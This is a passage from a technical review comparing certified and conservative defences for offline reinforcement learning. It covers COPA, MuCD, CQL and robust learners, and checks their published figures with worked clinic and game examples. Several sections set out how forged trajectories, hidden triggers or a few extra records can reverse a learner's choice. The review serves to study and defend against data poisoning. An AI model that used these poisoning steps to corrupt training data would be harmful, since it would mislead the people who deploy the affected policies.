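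Voting makes a learner certifiable but can also make it easier to attack. Suppose the clinic divides its 200 patients into ten parts, each with about five treated and 35 untreated records of ill patients, and all ten policies vote to treat. If treatment wins ties, the rule certifies that decision against five added patients. One invented patient with five failed treatments lowers the recovery rate in a part from about 90% to about 45%, so an attacker can reverse the vote by steering six such patients into six different parts, whereas misleading a single learner trained on the whole log took nine.

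### Borrowing votes from earlier states

In some states the vote is much closer than in the states just before them, so an attacker needs to change only a few policies there. Wu and colleagues propose adding up the votes over the last $W$ states instead of only the current state. This helps if the right action usually stays the same from one step to the next.

In one example, six policies vote between two actions. At the current state the vote is 3–3 and the first action wins the tie, so changing one policy can reverse the decision. Over the last seven states, the first action leads 36 to 6. An attacker who controls a policy that always chose the first action can switch its seven votes, which cuts the lead from 30 to 16. A second such policy cuts it to 2 and a third would reverse the decision, so the decision now tolerates changes to two policies.

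A more flexible version chooses the window with the largest average lead at each step, up to a set maximum length. In the same example, it tolerates only one change. An attacker who controls two policies can make the current state's vote 5–1 for the second action. A window of one then has the largest average lead, so the method switches to it.

Borrowed votes make the policy slower to react, and the cost depends heavily on the task. The table gives average rewards for DQN with 50 parts, without an attack:

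| Task | One ordinary policy | Vote on current state | Window of four | Flexible window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.0 | 11.0 | 11.7 | 11.9 |
| Breakout | 97.6 | 60.3 | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Highway driving | 28.9 | 29.1 | 13.4 | 22.5 |

In Freeway the player mostly walks forward, so votes from earlier steps are still useful. The right action changes often in the driving simulator and in Breakout, a game of bouncing a ball off a paddle. The driving policy changed its action at 56% of steps when it voted on the current state alone. With a window of four, it did so at 26% of steps, and its average tolerance fell from 7.2 changes to 6.3.

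### From single decisions to total reward

Wu and colleagues bound the total reward by searching the trajectories that a poisoned policy could produce. The search resembles the one in CROP, except that its branches come from changed votes instead of shifted observations.

At each state the search needs a list of the actions that $K$ changes could make the policy choose. For voting on the current state, counting votes gives this list. The attacker can give an action at most $K$ extra votes, each taken from a rival, so the action is possible only if $K$ transfers are enough to bring every rival below it. Suppose three actions have 10, 9 and 1 votes and $K$ is 5. The third action can reach 6 votes. If it loses ties, the first and second actions must both fall to 5, which takes nine transfers, but only five are available. Comparing the third action with the leading action alone would wrongly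 put it on the list, because five transfers are enough to overtake that one rival.

Using this list, the search raises $K$ step by step, as the CROP search raises $\varepsilon$, and records the lowest total reward it finds. The search has no noise to average over, so its bound has no error probability.

How exact these results are depends on the voting rule:

| Voting rule | Number of changes one decision tolerates | List of possible actions |
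|---|---|---|
| Current state | Exact | Exact |
| Fixed window | Exact | Finding the shortest valid list is NP-complete |
| Flexible window | Safe, but not exact | Safe; whether an exact method exists is open |

"Exact" means that one more change could alter the decision for some learning algorithm. No known method solves an NP-complete problem quickly in every case, so for the fixed window Wu and colleagues use a list of actions that may include some no attacker could force. The extra actions can only lower the reward bound, so it remains valid.

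The reward certificate for current-state voting has been described as tight, but the supporting theorem proves this only for the list of possible actions at a single state. The bound on total reward can still be too low, as in this small example constructed for this report. Three policies vote at each of three successive states, and the combined policy earns 1 for each correct action. A different policy is wrong at each state, so the correct action always wins 2–1. An attacker who controls one policy can reverse only the two votes in which that policy was right, so the worst possible total is 1. The search reports 0 because it treats each state separately, which allows the attacker to control a different policy at each one.

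COPA works only with a finite list of actions, because policies can't usefully vote on a continuous value such as a dose or steering angle. Like the CROP search, the reward search requires a fixed starting state and an environment with no randomness. Wu and colleagues suggest handling random environments by sampling the likely next states, which would make the bound probabilistic instead of certain, but they leave this for later work.

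The number of branches limits how many steps the search can cover. In the experiments, it covered 400 steps of Freeway, 75 of Breakout and all 30 of the driving task. Even without poisoning, the policies earned only 4 points in Freeway and 2 in Breakout in those steps, so there was little reward to certify.

### Noise in training as a certificate

Liu and colleagues call their method MuCD, for multi-level certified defences. It uses differential privacy, which computer scientists developed to protect the people whose records are in a dataset. A randomised calculation is differentially private if changing one record barely changes the probability of any result. Someone who sees the result therefore learns little about any one person. For the same reason, forging a few records has little effect on the result.

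Let $\mathcal M$ be a randomised training algorithm, and let $D$ and $\tilde D$ be two logs that differ by at most $r$ changes. For every set $S$ of policies, the algorithm must satisfy

$$\Pr[\mathcal M(D)\in S]\le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal M(\tilde D)\in S]+\delta.$$

Here $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ measure privacy, not the size of an attack or a shift. Liu and colleagues call this kind of inequality an outcomes guarantee. The value of $\epsilon$ depends on $r$, and when $\delta=0$ it is at most $r$ times the value for one change.

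At each step, the trainer draws a small random sample of rows and computes gradients, the directions in which the data would move the network's parameters. To protect against altered rows, it shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$ and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$. Because the sample is small, a given altered row is usually not in it.

Protecting against altered trajectories requires limiting each trajectory's total effect on training. For each sampled trajectory, the trainer copies the network, trains the copy on that trajectory and limits the length of the total change to $C$. It then averages the changes, adds noise and updates the real network. Liu and colleagues adapted this method from federated learning, where it limits the influence of one user's data.

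The reward bound takes three lines. Let $X$ be the value of the trained policy, between 0 and $b$, and let $J$ and $\tilde J$ be its averages over training runs on $D$ and $\tilde D$. As in the certificate against shifted observations, write the average as an integral over levels $x$. Applying the outcomes guarantee at every level gives

$$J=\int_0^b\Pr_D[X>x]\,dx\ \le\ \int_0^b\big(e^{\epsilon}\Pr_{\tilde D}[X>x]+\delta\big)\,dx=e^{\epsilon}\tilde J+b\delta,$$

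and rearranging this gives

$$\tilde J\ \ge\ e^{-\epsilon}(J-b\delta).$$

Nothing here depends on how actions lead to rewards. The bound therefore covers continuous actions and random environments, where COPA's search does not work. (If returns can be negative, the corresponding bound shrinks the average gains by $e^{-\epsilon}$ and enlarges the average losses by $e^{\epsilon}$.)

A second form uses Rényi differential privacy, which keeps more accurate account of the privacy lost over many training steps. It has an extra parameter $\alpha>1$ and replaces the right-hand side of the guarantee with $(e^{\epsilon}\Pr[\mathcal M(\tilde D)\in S])^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$. The same integration, followed by Hölder's inequality to move the power outside the integral, gives

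$$\tilde J\ \ge\ e^{-\epsilon}\big(b^{-1/\alpha}J\big)^{\alpha/(\alpha-1)}.$$

On a scale where $b=1$, this bound is $e^{-\epsilon}J^{\alpha/(\alpha-1)}$. With $J=0.8$, $\epsilon=0.5$ and $\alpha=10$, it is 0.47. The Rényi form improves on the other form because its accounting usually gives a smaller $\epsilon$ for the same training run. For DQN on Freeway at noise level 2, a decision tolerates an average of 58.7 altered trajectories under the Rényi form and 0.7 under the other.

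To certify actions, Liu and colleagues train 50 policies on the same log with independent noise and count their votes. They estimate a lower limit on the leading action's share and an upper limit on the runner-up's, then find the largest $r$ for which the changes allowed by the outcomes guarantee cannot reverse the order. Suppose all 50 policies agree, there are three actions as in Freeway, and the permitted error is 0.001. The lower limit on the leading action's share is then 0.85, which leaves at most 0.15 for the others. With $\delta=0$, the decision is safe only while $e^{-\epsilon}\times0.85$ exceeds $e^{\epsilon}\times0.15$, so $\epsilon$ must stay below about 0.88 even in this best case.

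The permitted error applies to each state separately, as with the certified radii in CROP. An analyst certifying a full game of Freeway would therefore have to divide the permitted error among about 2,000 steps.

### Measuring the average reward

The reward bound needs a lower limit on $J$. Liu and colleagues play ten episodes with each of the 50 policies and apply the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality to the 500 returns. With error probability 0.001 the margin is

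$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.001)}{2\times500}}=0.087,$$

and the lower limit on the average is the observed average minus 0.087 of the reward range $b$.

The inequality assumes independent draws, but these returns are not independent, because the ten episodes from each policy all depend on what that training run learned. If training sometimes fails, one bad run gives ten bad returns. Only the 50 training runs are independent, and with 50 draws the margin is 0.28.

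For example, if returns average 80% of the range and $\epsilon$ is 0.5, the certified value is 0.43 with the smaller margin and 0.32 with the valid one. To reduce the valid margin, the analyst would have to train more policies, since playing more episodes with the same ones would not help. Reducing it to 0.087 would take 500 policies.

The margin is wider because the proof makes no assumption about how much returns vary and so must allow for large variation, not because the reported averages are wrong. In a separate test on HalfCheetah, 150 runs under attack gave an average return of 79.7 with a 95% interval of only ±0.4, so the returns there vary little.

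$J$ is also an average over training runs, not the value of any one trained policy. If half the runs produce a perfect policy and half a useless one, $J$ is the midpoint of the reward range, but a clinic that installs one policy may get a useless one. The reward bound also does not apply to the majority-vote policy, because each episode measures only one of the 50 policies.

### What the protection costs

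The table gives the results for two games. The last column is the number of trajectories that can be altered without changing a decision, averaged over the states in the game.

| Game and learner | Protection | Reward without attack | Trajectories tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, DQN | None | 20.1 | – |
| | MuCD, noise 1 | 16.9 | 32.6 |
| | MuCD, noise 2 | 16.6 | 58.7 |
| | MuCD, noise 3 | 16.0 | 102.4 |
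| | COPA, 50 parts | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Breakout, DQN | None | 385.4 | – |
| | MuCD, noise 1 | 366.6 | 3.2 |
| | MuCD, noise 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| | MuCD, noise 2 | 268.4 | 16.9 |
| | COPA, 50 parts | 325.7 | 6.6 |

On Freeway, adding noise at level 1 lowers the reward by 3.2 points. Tripling that noise lowers it by only another 0.9 points and triples the tolerance to poisoned trajectories. MuCD tolerates nearly six times as many poisoned trajectories as COPA at about the same reward.

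The results on Breakout are less encouraging. At about the same reward, the certified tolerance is 7.6 poisoned trajectories, compared with 6.6 for COPA. More noise raises the tolerance, but DQN loses 30% of its reward by noise level 2. At that level, C51, an algorithm that learns the whole distribution of returns, tolerates 21.7 trajectories, but its reward falls from 389.3 to 102.7, so the certificate mostly protects poor performance.

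Liu and colleagues report only one reward for each noise level, although protecting rows and protecting trajectories require different training algorithms, so it's unclear from the table whether the policy that tolerates 102.4 poisoned trajectories is the one that scored 16.0.

The HalfCheetah robot has continuous actions, so only the reward bound applies. Reward without an attack fell from 96.5 to 90.5, 87.0 and 83.4 as the noise level rose from 0 to 3. At noise level 2, the certified average was 48.8 with 200 of the 2,000 trajectories altered, about half of what the unprotected policy earns, and 23.2 with 400 altered. Assuming a reward range of 100, replacing the margin of 0.087 with 0.28 lowers the 48.8 to 37 or less.

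Actual attacks did much less damage than the bounds allow. Reversing the sign of every reward left an average of 68.5 when 200 trajectories were attacked and 61.0 when 400 were. Replacing the rewards with random numbers left averages of 79.7 and 75.9, respectively. These attacks changed only rewards and did not adapt to the training algorithm, so a more sophisticated attack could probably come closer to the bound.

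### Is the gain as large as it looks?

Liu and colleagues report in their headline comparison that up to 7% of the training data can be poisoned with a loss of at most half the performance, compared with 0.008% for COPA. Their detailed figure for Freeway is 7.17%. The checks below are calculations from the two papers' published details, and neither paper makes them.

The Freeway log in MuCD has 976 trajectories, and 7.17% of that is 70. COPA's 0.008% must come from another log, because 0.008% of 976 is less than a tenth of one trajectory. Wu and colleagues trained on 121,892 Freeway trajectories, and ten of those make 0.0082%. The Breakout figures fit the same explanation, since 2.05% of MuCD's 3,648 trajectories is about 75 and 0.0075% of COPA's 209,049 is about 16.

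So the percentages differ by a factor of about 900 mainly because one log is 125 times as long as the other. Counted in trajectories, the figures on Freeway are 70 for MuCD and 10 for COPA. Even these aren't directly comparable, because COPA's figure applies to the first 400 steps of one game with a fixed start, and MuCD's applies to the average over full games.

COPA's tolerance would also grow with the log if the number of parts grew too. Splitting 976 trajectories into 50 parts puts about 20 in each. With parts of that size, the longer log would be split into about 6,200, which would raise the ceiling on COPA's tolerance to about 3,100 poisoned trajectories, or 2.6% of the log. Nobody has tested this, and it would take 6,200 training runs.

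The comparison of single decisions has a similar problem. Liu and colleagues give COPA an average tolerance of 10.1 on Freeway with DQN, but Wu and colleagues measured 16.8 with the same number of parts, probably because their log was much longer and each policy learned from about 2,400 trajectories. MuCD's 102.4 is about ten times the lower figure but about six times the higher one.

The two papers also count replacements differently. COPA's ten changes cover five replaced trajectories, whereas Liu and colleagues count an altered trajectory as one change, so their 70 changes appear to cover 70 replacements. Their training algorithm may not support that count, because it sizes the noise for one trajectory's contribution, which has length at most $C$. Replacing a trajectory with a forgery that pushes the network the opposite way can change the sum of contributions by as much as $2C$. Unless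 their privacy accounting allows for this, the 70 changes cover only 35 replacements, and MuCD's advantage is again a factor of seven.

The algorithm for altered rows has a related problem. As printed, it limits the gradient of a whole batch, although the text describes limiting each row's gradient. A single forged row could then reverse the batch gradient, which is also a change of $2C$. An implementer should limit each row separately.

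The largest tolerance on Freeway, 136 trajectories at noise level 3, is hard to reconcile with a long training run. Suppose 136 forged trajectories all push the network in one direction, each by the full $C$ whenever the trainer samples it, and the genuine ones don't push that way. Even when the vote is unanimous, the winner's guaranteed share is 0.85, and a total push of 1.05 noise standard deviations is enough to lower it to one half.

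Liu and colleagues set the sampling rate to give batches of 32. If that means 32 trajectories, each step includes about 4.5 forged ones on average. These shift the update by $4.5C$ against noise of $3C$, so a single step exceeds the limit. If each step uses only one trajectory on average, training reaches the limit after about 500 steps. The paper reports neither the number of steps nor the $\epsilon$ behind each tolerance, so readers cannot tell which case applies.

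Whatever the settings were, the same arithmetic limits how much the network could learn from the genuine data. If 136 trajectories can shift the network by at most 1.05 standard deviations in any direction, all 976 can shift it by at most 7.5, which is a weak signal for learning a complicated game. Freeway may be simple enough that always walking forward works well. Such a policy would need no data and would tolerate any amount of poisoning, so its reward would be a useful baseline. Before relying on the tolerances, an analyst should run the privacy accounting for their own training set-up, using the actual number of steps and the sensitivity that replacements require.

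### Certificates that still need trials

Like the smoothing bounds, MuCD's reward bound is not an offline certificate, because measuring $J$ requires running the unapproved policies. COPA's search also requires taking actions in the environment to observe what happens next.

The action certificates don't have this problem, because they need only an observation and the trained policies' votes. An analyst can compute them for the states in a log and see what share of the decisions in those states an attacker could have changed, though the deployed policy may visit other states.

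Off-policy lower limits could in principle replace the played episodes. The analyst would compute one for each of the 50 policies, using a separate log that the attacker could not reach, and average them. All 50 limits would have to hold simultaneously, and the analyst would still need to subtract 0.26 of the range from the average because there are only 50 training runs (by the one-sided Hoeffding inequality). No one has published a test of this combination, and the wide margin means it would suit only policies with high estimated values.

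### When the log may already be poisoned

The guarantees in both papers start from the policy trained on clean data and bound the effect of altering up to $r$ trajectories. But a defender usually has a log that may already contain forged trajectories, and no clean copy to compare it with.

For single decisions, the guarantee also holds when the defender starts from a poisoned log, because the number of changes separating two logs is the same in either direction. Suppose 50 policies trained on the suspect log vote 35 to 15 for an action that would also win a tie. The same action then wins for every log within ten changes of the suspect one. If the attacker made at most ten changes, the clean log is among these, so training on it would have produced the same action at that state, though that action may still be a poor one.

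This also gives some protection against hidden triggers. A defender can check the vote on each observation as it arrives, including one that contains the trigger. If the margin is large enough, the planted trajectories cannot have changed the decision. This works only when the poisoning is small, and the attack by Gong and colleagues altered 10% of the rows. Altering 10% of whole trajectories in a log of 976 would mean changing about 98, but a vote among 50 policies can tolerate at most 25 changes.

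The reward bound is less useful in reverse. If the defender puts the measured reward of the policy trained on the suspect log into $e^{-\epsilon}(J-b\delta)$, the result is a lower bound on the reward of the policy that the clean log would have produced, which the defender doesn't have. A defender who can safely play hundreds of episodes has already measured the reward from their own training runs directly.

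The other half of the inequality is more informative, because it limits how much the attack can have reduced the reward. The average reward from training on the clean log is at most $e^{\epsilon}$ times the average from the suspect log, plus $b\delta$. Suppose the policies trained on the suspect log average 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, leaving sampling error aside. With $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$, clean data would have given at most about 0.66, so finding the forgeries and retraining by the same method would gain little. With $\epsilon=0.5$ the limit is about 0.99, so the defender cannot rule out that the attack lowered the average by nearly 0.4.

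The lower bound is most useful before an attack, to someone who has a trusted log. A hospital that retrains every month on records passing through an outside contractor could certify its training method on a log it has checked by hand. The bound would then apply to a retrained policy if the contractor's copy differs from the checked log by at most $r$ trajectories. But genuine new patients' records also count as changes, so they would use up the limit of $r$ unless the hospital checked them and certified the method again.

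## Choosing between conservative learning and a certificate

A clinic can also forgo a certificate and use a conservative learner, which tends to avoid actions with few records. These learners take little compute to run and often find far better policies than the one that produced the log. Papers on these learners also prove guarantees, but most compare the learned policy with the best possible one or with the physicians, and the size of the gap depends on unknown quantities.

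### Pessimism

Pessimism means choosing actions by a value estimate minus a penalty for statistical uncertainty. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, explain why it is needed using a single choice among actions. Suppose a log has 10,000 records of an action worth 0.5 on average and one record each of 100 worthless actions, and every reward includes noise of standard deviation 1. The highest reward recorded for a worthless action will be about 2.5 by chance, and a learner that compares averages will pick that action. Subtracting 3.5 standard errors from each average gives lower limits that all hold at once with 95% confidence. This reduces the good action's estimate to 0.47 and the lucky action's to about −1.0.

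Their algorithm, PEVI, works backwards from the last step. At step $h$ it estimates the reward plus the value of the next state for each state-action pair, subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$, and picks the action with the highest result. With probability at least $1-\xi$, the penalty must be at least as large as the estimate's error for every pair and every step at once. The learned policy $\hat\pi$ then satisfies

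$$V^{\pi^*}(s_1)-V^{\hat\pi}(s_1)\ \le\ 2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big],$$

where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy and the expectation follows the path that it would take. A thinly recorded action therefore does no harm unless the optimal policy uses it. For linear problems, Jin and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than factors of the dimension and the horizon. But an analyst can't compute the right-hand side, because it depends on where an unknown policy would go.

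The same argument also gives a bound an analyst can compute. Each penalised estimate is at most the true expected reward plus the estimate for the next state. Applying this inequality backwards from the final step shows that PEVI's value for the starting state is at most the learned policy's true value, again with probability $1-\xi$. This is a valid lower confidence limit, and it needs no held-out data because the penalty covers every action the learner might have chosen.

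For the clinic, the estimated recovery rate under treatment and the estimated chance of staying well are both 0.90. Hoeffding's inequality, with 1.25% error allowed for each of the four state-action pairs, gives them lower limits of 0.69 and 0.84. With these limits, the pessimistic learner still treats ill patients, and its lower limit on the policy's value is 0.72 if the number of records for each pair is taken as fixed. The lower limit from half the patients was higher, at 0.78, but relied on a normal approximation.

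In larger problems the penalty is often too big for this limit to be useful. For linear problems, Jin and colleagues use $\Gamma_h=\beta\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi}$, where $\phi$ is the feature vector and $\Lambda_h$ measures how much data the log has in each direction. They set $\beta=c\,dH\sqrt{\ln(2dHK/\xi)}$ for $d$ features, $K$ trajectories and an unspecified constant $c$. If the clinic applies this formula to its five-week log, with one feature for each pair and $c=1$, the penalty for treating a patient in the first week is about 14, although values can only range from 0 to 5.

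The theorem assumes that every logged reward and next state came from the real environment, though Jin and colleagues allow an adversary to choose the logged actions.

### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the target of so many of the poisoning attacks, builds its caution into the training of the Q-function. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, minimise

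$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q-y)^2\big],$$

where $y$ is the usual training target. The first part lowers the estimates for actions that the policy $\pi$ favours and raises them for actions in the log, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly. With unlimited data, it lowers the policy's estimated value by $\alpha$ times the discounted sum of

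$$D_{\text{CQL}}(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}-1\Big)$$

over the states visited. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies this quantity as a chi-squared divergence between the two policies. It is zero when the policy copies the log.

For the clinic's target policy, the penalty before multiplying by $\alpha$ is 7 at an ill patient, whom the physicians treated one time in eight, and 0.11 at a well one. Its average over the policy's discounted time is 1.42. At $\alpha=0.01$, the estimated value of the target policy drops from 0.81 to 0.80, and the learned policy still treats every ill patient. At $\alpha=0.1$, the estimate drops to 0.67, and the learner selects a policy that treats about 40% of ill patients. The true value of this second policy is 0.76, which is better than the physicians' 0.72 but achieves less than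 half of the available gain.

A finite log adds sampling error, so $\alpha$ has to be large enough to outweigh it. The theorem's condition for a valid lower bound at every state is

$$\alpha>\frac{C\,R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\;\max_s\frac{1}{\sqrt{|D(s)|}\;D_{\text{CQL}}(s)},$$

where $|D(s)|$ counts the records at $s$ and $C$ depends on the variance of rewards and transitions. For the clinic's policy with $C=1$, this requires $\alpha$ above 3.7. The penalty then averages 5.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the bound is valid and empty. Asking only for a bound on the average over the policy's visits would allow $\alpha=0.30$ and an estimate of about 0.38. For a policy that copies the physicians exactly, no $\alpha$ is large enough, because the penalty vanishes and the sampling error does not.

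A second theorem bounds how much worse the learned policy can be than the physicians'. With constants of 1, the sampling part of this bound is about 17 for the clinic's policy, although no policy can earn more than 10. The bound does shrink with more data.

Kumar and colleagues also compared trained networks' value estimates with actual returns on three Hopper datasets. CQL underestimated the returns by 43.2, 10.9 and 7.5. Taking the lowest value from an ensemble of 20 networks overestimated them by 2,470 to 885,000. CQL's bound therefore held in these tests, but it has not been proved for deep networks, and three datasets cannot establish a 95% confidence level.

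The stronger case for CQL is its returns. On a Hopper log that mixed random and expert behaviour, CQL scored 110.5, compared with 10.1 for copying the logged actions and 11.1 for the best earlier offline method. In a medium-sized maze, where the learner had to join parts of different trajectories, it scored 61.2 and the other methods all scored 0. The advantage depends on the log. On logs from a single policy, CQL often did about as well as older methods, and the 2021 paper reports that CQL's performance falls as the share of random data rises.

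### Sets of values and sets of environments

Another way to be cautious is to plan for the worst case in a set of value estimates. SAC-N trains $N$ Q-networks and uses the lowest estimate for each action. Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this ignores how the estimates for different actions vary together across networks. Suppose one network values two actions at 1 and 0, and another values them at 0 and 1. SAC-N values both actions at 0. But a policy that chooses between them with equal probability earns 0.5 under either network, so its worst case is 0.5 if the set keeps each network's values together.

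Chenreddy and Delage's method, ERSAC, replaces the ensemble with a set of possible values, usually an ellipsoid around values sampled from a single network. They designed it for logs whose behaviour policy systematically avoided some actions, such as those of a risk-averse operator who always replaces a machine before it can fail. The ellipsoid covers a chosen share of the network's samples, but that share is not the probability that the ellipsoid contains the true value. They warn that without extra regularisation, training can shrink the samples to a single point, which makes the learner no longer conservative.

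Distributionally robust learning instead plans for the worst case over a set of environments. *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (Shi and Chi, 2024) considers every environment whose transition probabilities lie within a KL divergence $\sigma$ of the one that produced the log. Its algorithm combines worst-case planning with a pessimistic penalty for the log's limited data. This approach suits a clinic that expects next year's patients to respond differently from those in the log. With $\sigma=0.1$, the recovery rate under treatment may fall from 0.90 to 0.74.

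The guarantee is a sample size. With $S$ states and $H$ steps, the learned policy comes within $\epsilon$ of the best worst-case value once the log has about

$$\frac{S\,C^*\,H^5}{P_{\min}\,\sigma^2\,\epsilon^2}$$

samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. For the clinic's five weeks, with $\sigma=0.1$, $\epsilon=0.5$, a smallest transition probability $P_{\min}$ of 0.1 and $C^*=1$, that is 25 million. Both $C^*$, which measures data support, and $P_{\min}$ refer to the unknown optimal robust policy, so an analyst can't check the condition from the log.

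An attack on observations acts like a change of environment if the policy is fixed. For the clinic's policy, the shift of 1.5 has the same effect as lowering the recovery rate under treatment from 0.90 to 0.50. A set with $\sigma=0.51$ includes this change. But it also includes environments where well patients relapse half the time, which the attacker cannot cause, and the worst-case value over the set is 0.45, compared with 0.70 under the attack.

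In *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025) come much closer to a certificate by estimating a lower bound on a given policy's value. The bound is the policy's lowest value across all environments that fit the log to within a distance $\rho$. The probability that it exceeds the true value falls roughly as $e^{-\rho T}$ for a log of $T$ steps. They prove that no other estimator is less conservative if its probability of overestimating the value falls at least this fast.

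This optimality holds for long logs and a fixed $\rho$. At $\rho=0.01$, the permitted chance of error is about 1 in 22,000 after 1,000 steps and practically zero after 10,000. An analyst who wants a 95% limit throughout has to shrink $\rho$ as the log grows, which the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem also applies only to the long-run average reward in problems with finitely many states. For the clinic's policy, that average is 0.90 instead of 0.81, because the first week's illness no longer counts. Computing the worst case is NP-hard, and the proposed algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of states and actions. Like CoinDICE, the method assumes genuine records.

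### How forged records get past a penalty

Suppose a learner scores each action by its average reward minus $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of records for that action. A good action has a mean of 0.6 over 1,000 records and scores 0.57. A bad action has ten genuine records with a mean of 0.1, so it scores −0.22 and the learner avoids it.

An attacker now adds 100 forged records of the bad action, each with reward 1. They raise the action's average reward to 0.92 and reduce its penalty from 0.32 to 0.10, which weakens the protection against an inflated estimate. The action now scores 0.82, so the learner picks it. Adding 25 forged records, or 2.4% of the log, would have been enough.

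CQL fails in the same way. At $\alpha=0.01$, a policy that always takes the bad action receives a penalty of 1.0 when the data contain only the ten genuine records. Adding the forgeries reduces the penalty to 0.09, and the policy then scores 0.83, compared with 0.60 for the good action.

If the learner also subtracts the corruption allowance $k/n$, with $k=100$, it chooses the good action instead. The good action's score falls by 100/1,000 to 0.47, and the bad action's falls by 100/110 to −0.09. Setting $k=32$ is enough to change the choice, but the reported limits are guaranteed to hold despite the forgeries only if $k$ is at least 100.

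The allowance can make the learner reject a good action. If all 110 records had been genuine, the action would have been worth 0.92, and the learner would still have rejected it.

### Learners designed for attacks

Conservatism can also leave a policy fragile when someone alters its observations. In *RORL*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022) attacked a CQL policy for the Walker2D robot by moving each normalised reading by up to 0.15 in the direction that changed the policy most. Even small shifts cut the policy's performance considerably. CQL's training had produced a Q-function whose values jumped between neighbouring states.

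RORL trains an ensemble of Q-networks with two additional losses. The first finds the nearby state where the estimate differs most from the estimate at the logged state, and reduces the difference. It can be weighted to penalize overestimates more than underestimates. Smoothing alone could spread high values into regions without data, so the second loss lowers the estimates for the policy's own actions at shifted states by an amount equal to the networks' disagreement. A similar smoothing term keeps the policy's action probabilities from changing much when the observed state shifts.

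Yang and colleagues report that RORL achieves leading scores on the D4RL tasks without an attack, using fewer networks than the previous best method. They also report better returns than other ensemble methods under several attacks. Adding their smoothing loss to CQL made it markedly more robust on Walker2D. Their theorem again bounds the gap between the learned policy and the optimal one in linear problems. RORL trains only against shifts that a gradient search finds, so it gives no bound on the policy's value under attack.

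False records can cause a loss that no learner can avoid. Suppose a log has 1,000 records for each of ten actions, and an attacker alters 1% of it. All 100 false records can go to one action, where they make up 10% of that action's data and can move its mean by 0.1. If the log shows that action at 0.5 and the others at 0.55, its true mean could be 0.5 or 0.6. Whichever action the learner chooses, it loses 0.05 in one of the two cases, however much data it has. With $d$ actions and a false share $\varepsilon$, the unavoidable loss is $d\varepsilon/2$. Zhang and colleagues (2022), who developed a corruption-robust form of value iteration, prove a limit of the same order for linear problems.

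Their value iteration fits each step with a regression that tolerates outliers. Ye and colleagues (2023) instead weight the records by uncertainty, so that a false record has less influence in a region with few records. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2025) compares the resulting bounds with its own for problems where only $s$ of the $d$ features matter. The table shows how far the learned policy can fall short of the optimal one, up to constants and logarithmic factors.

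| What the log covers | Earlier bound | Sparse bound |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination of features | $H^3\sqrt d\,\varepsilon/\xi$ (Zhang; Ye) | $H^3 s\sqrt\varepsilon/\xi$ |
| Only the optimal policy's path | $H^3\sqrt{d\kappa\varepsilon}$ (Zhang) | $H^3\sqrt{s\kappa\varepsilon}$ |

Here $\xi$ measures how much data the log has in the direction it covers least, and $\kappa$ measures how much more the optimal policy relies on a direction than the log does. With 1,000 features, ten of them relevant, and 1% of trajectories false, the sparse bound in the second row is a tenth of the earlier one. In the first row, the sparse bound is about three times as large as the earlier one, but unlike the earlier bounds, it doesn't require far more trajectories than features.

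Sparsity also changes which algorithm works. Value iteration subtracts a penalty at each state and action, and when the relevant features are unknown, the penalty has to account for all of them. Tran and colleagues avoid this pointwise penalty with an actor-critic method, which alternates between evaluating and improving a policy. Their most accurate regression has an error of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$, but it requires a search over subsets of features that is infeasible in general. The fast version's error is of order $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. At 1% corruption ($\varepsilon = 0.01$), these errors are 0.10 and 0.32, ignoring constants.

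None of these bounds would help the clinic approve a policy. With five weeks, four features, $\kappa=8$ and false data for 1% of patients, the earlier bound in the second row is about 71 on a scale from 0 to 5. It is useful for showing which quantities make the effect of corruption worse.

Some learners resist corruption in practice without such a bound. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) lost much less performance than CQL in the poisoning tests by Qiu and colleagues. Robust IQL adds a Huber loss, which stops a few extreme training targets from dominating the fit, and takes a low quantile of an ensemble's estimates. But ordinary IQL did badly when He and colleagues altered the logged actions, so resilience to one attack may not carry over to another.

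### The trade-off

| | Conservative learners (PEVI, CQL) | Learners designed for a threat (RORL, distributionally robust, corruption-robust) | Smoothing certificate from a log | Poisoning certificate (COPA, MuCD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat covered | Chance error where records are few | Shifted observations, a changed environment, or false records, depending on the method | Any shifts within a stated budget | A stated number of altered trajectories |
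| Main assumptions | Genuine records; support for a good policy | A correct guess at the size of the threat | Genuine records; support for the noisy policy; a known reward range | True observations after deployment; control over training |
| Clean reward lost | Little if the log supports a good policy; more as $\alpha$ grows | Depends on the method; RORL reports no loss on D4RL | Whatever the noise costs: 0.01 in the clinic at $\sigma=1$ | Often substantial: 16% to 20% for MuCD on Freeway |
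| Computing | One training run | Several networks, or a search at every update | One interval calculation after training | Typically 50 training runs |
| Trial runs of the policy | None to train, but needed to measure its value | The same | None | None for single decisions; needed for reward |
| Bound becomes empty | Usually, with the published constants | Usually, with the published constants | When the total shift reaches about three noise standard deviations | When the changes outnumber half the voters (COPA) or the privacy loss is large (MuCD) |

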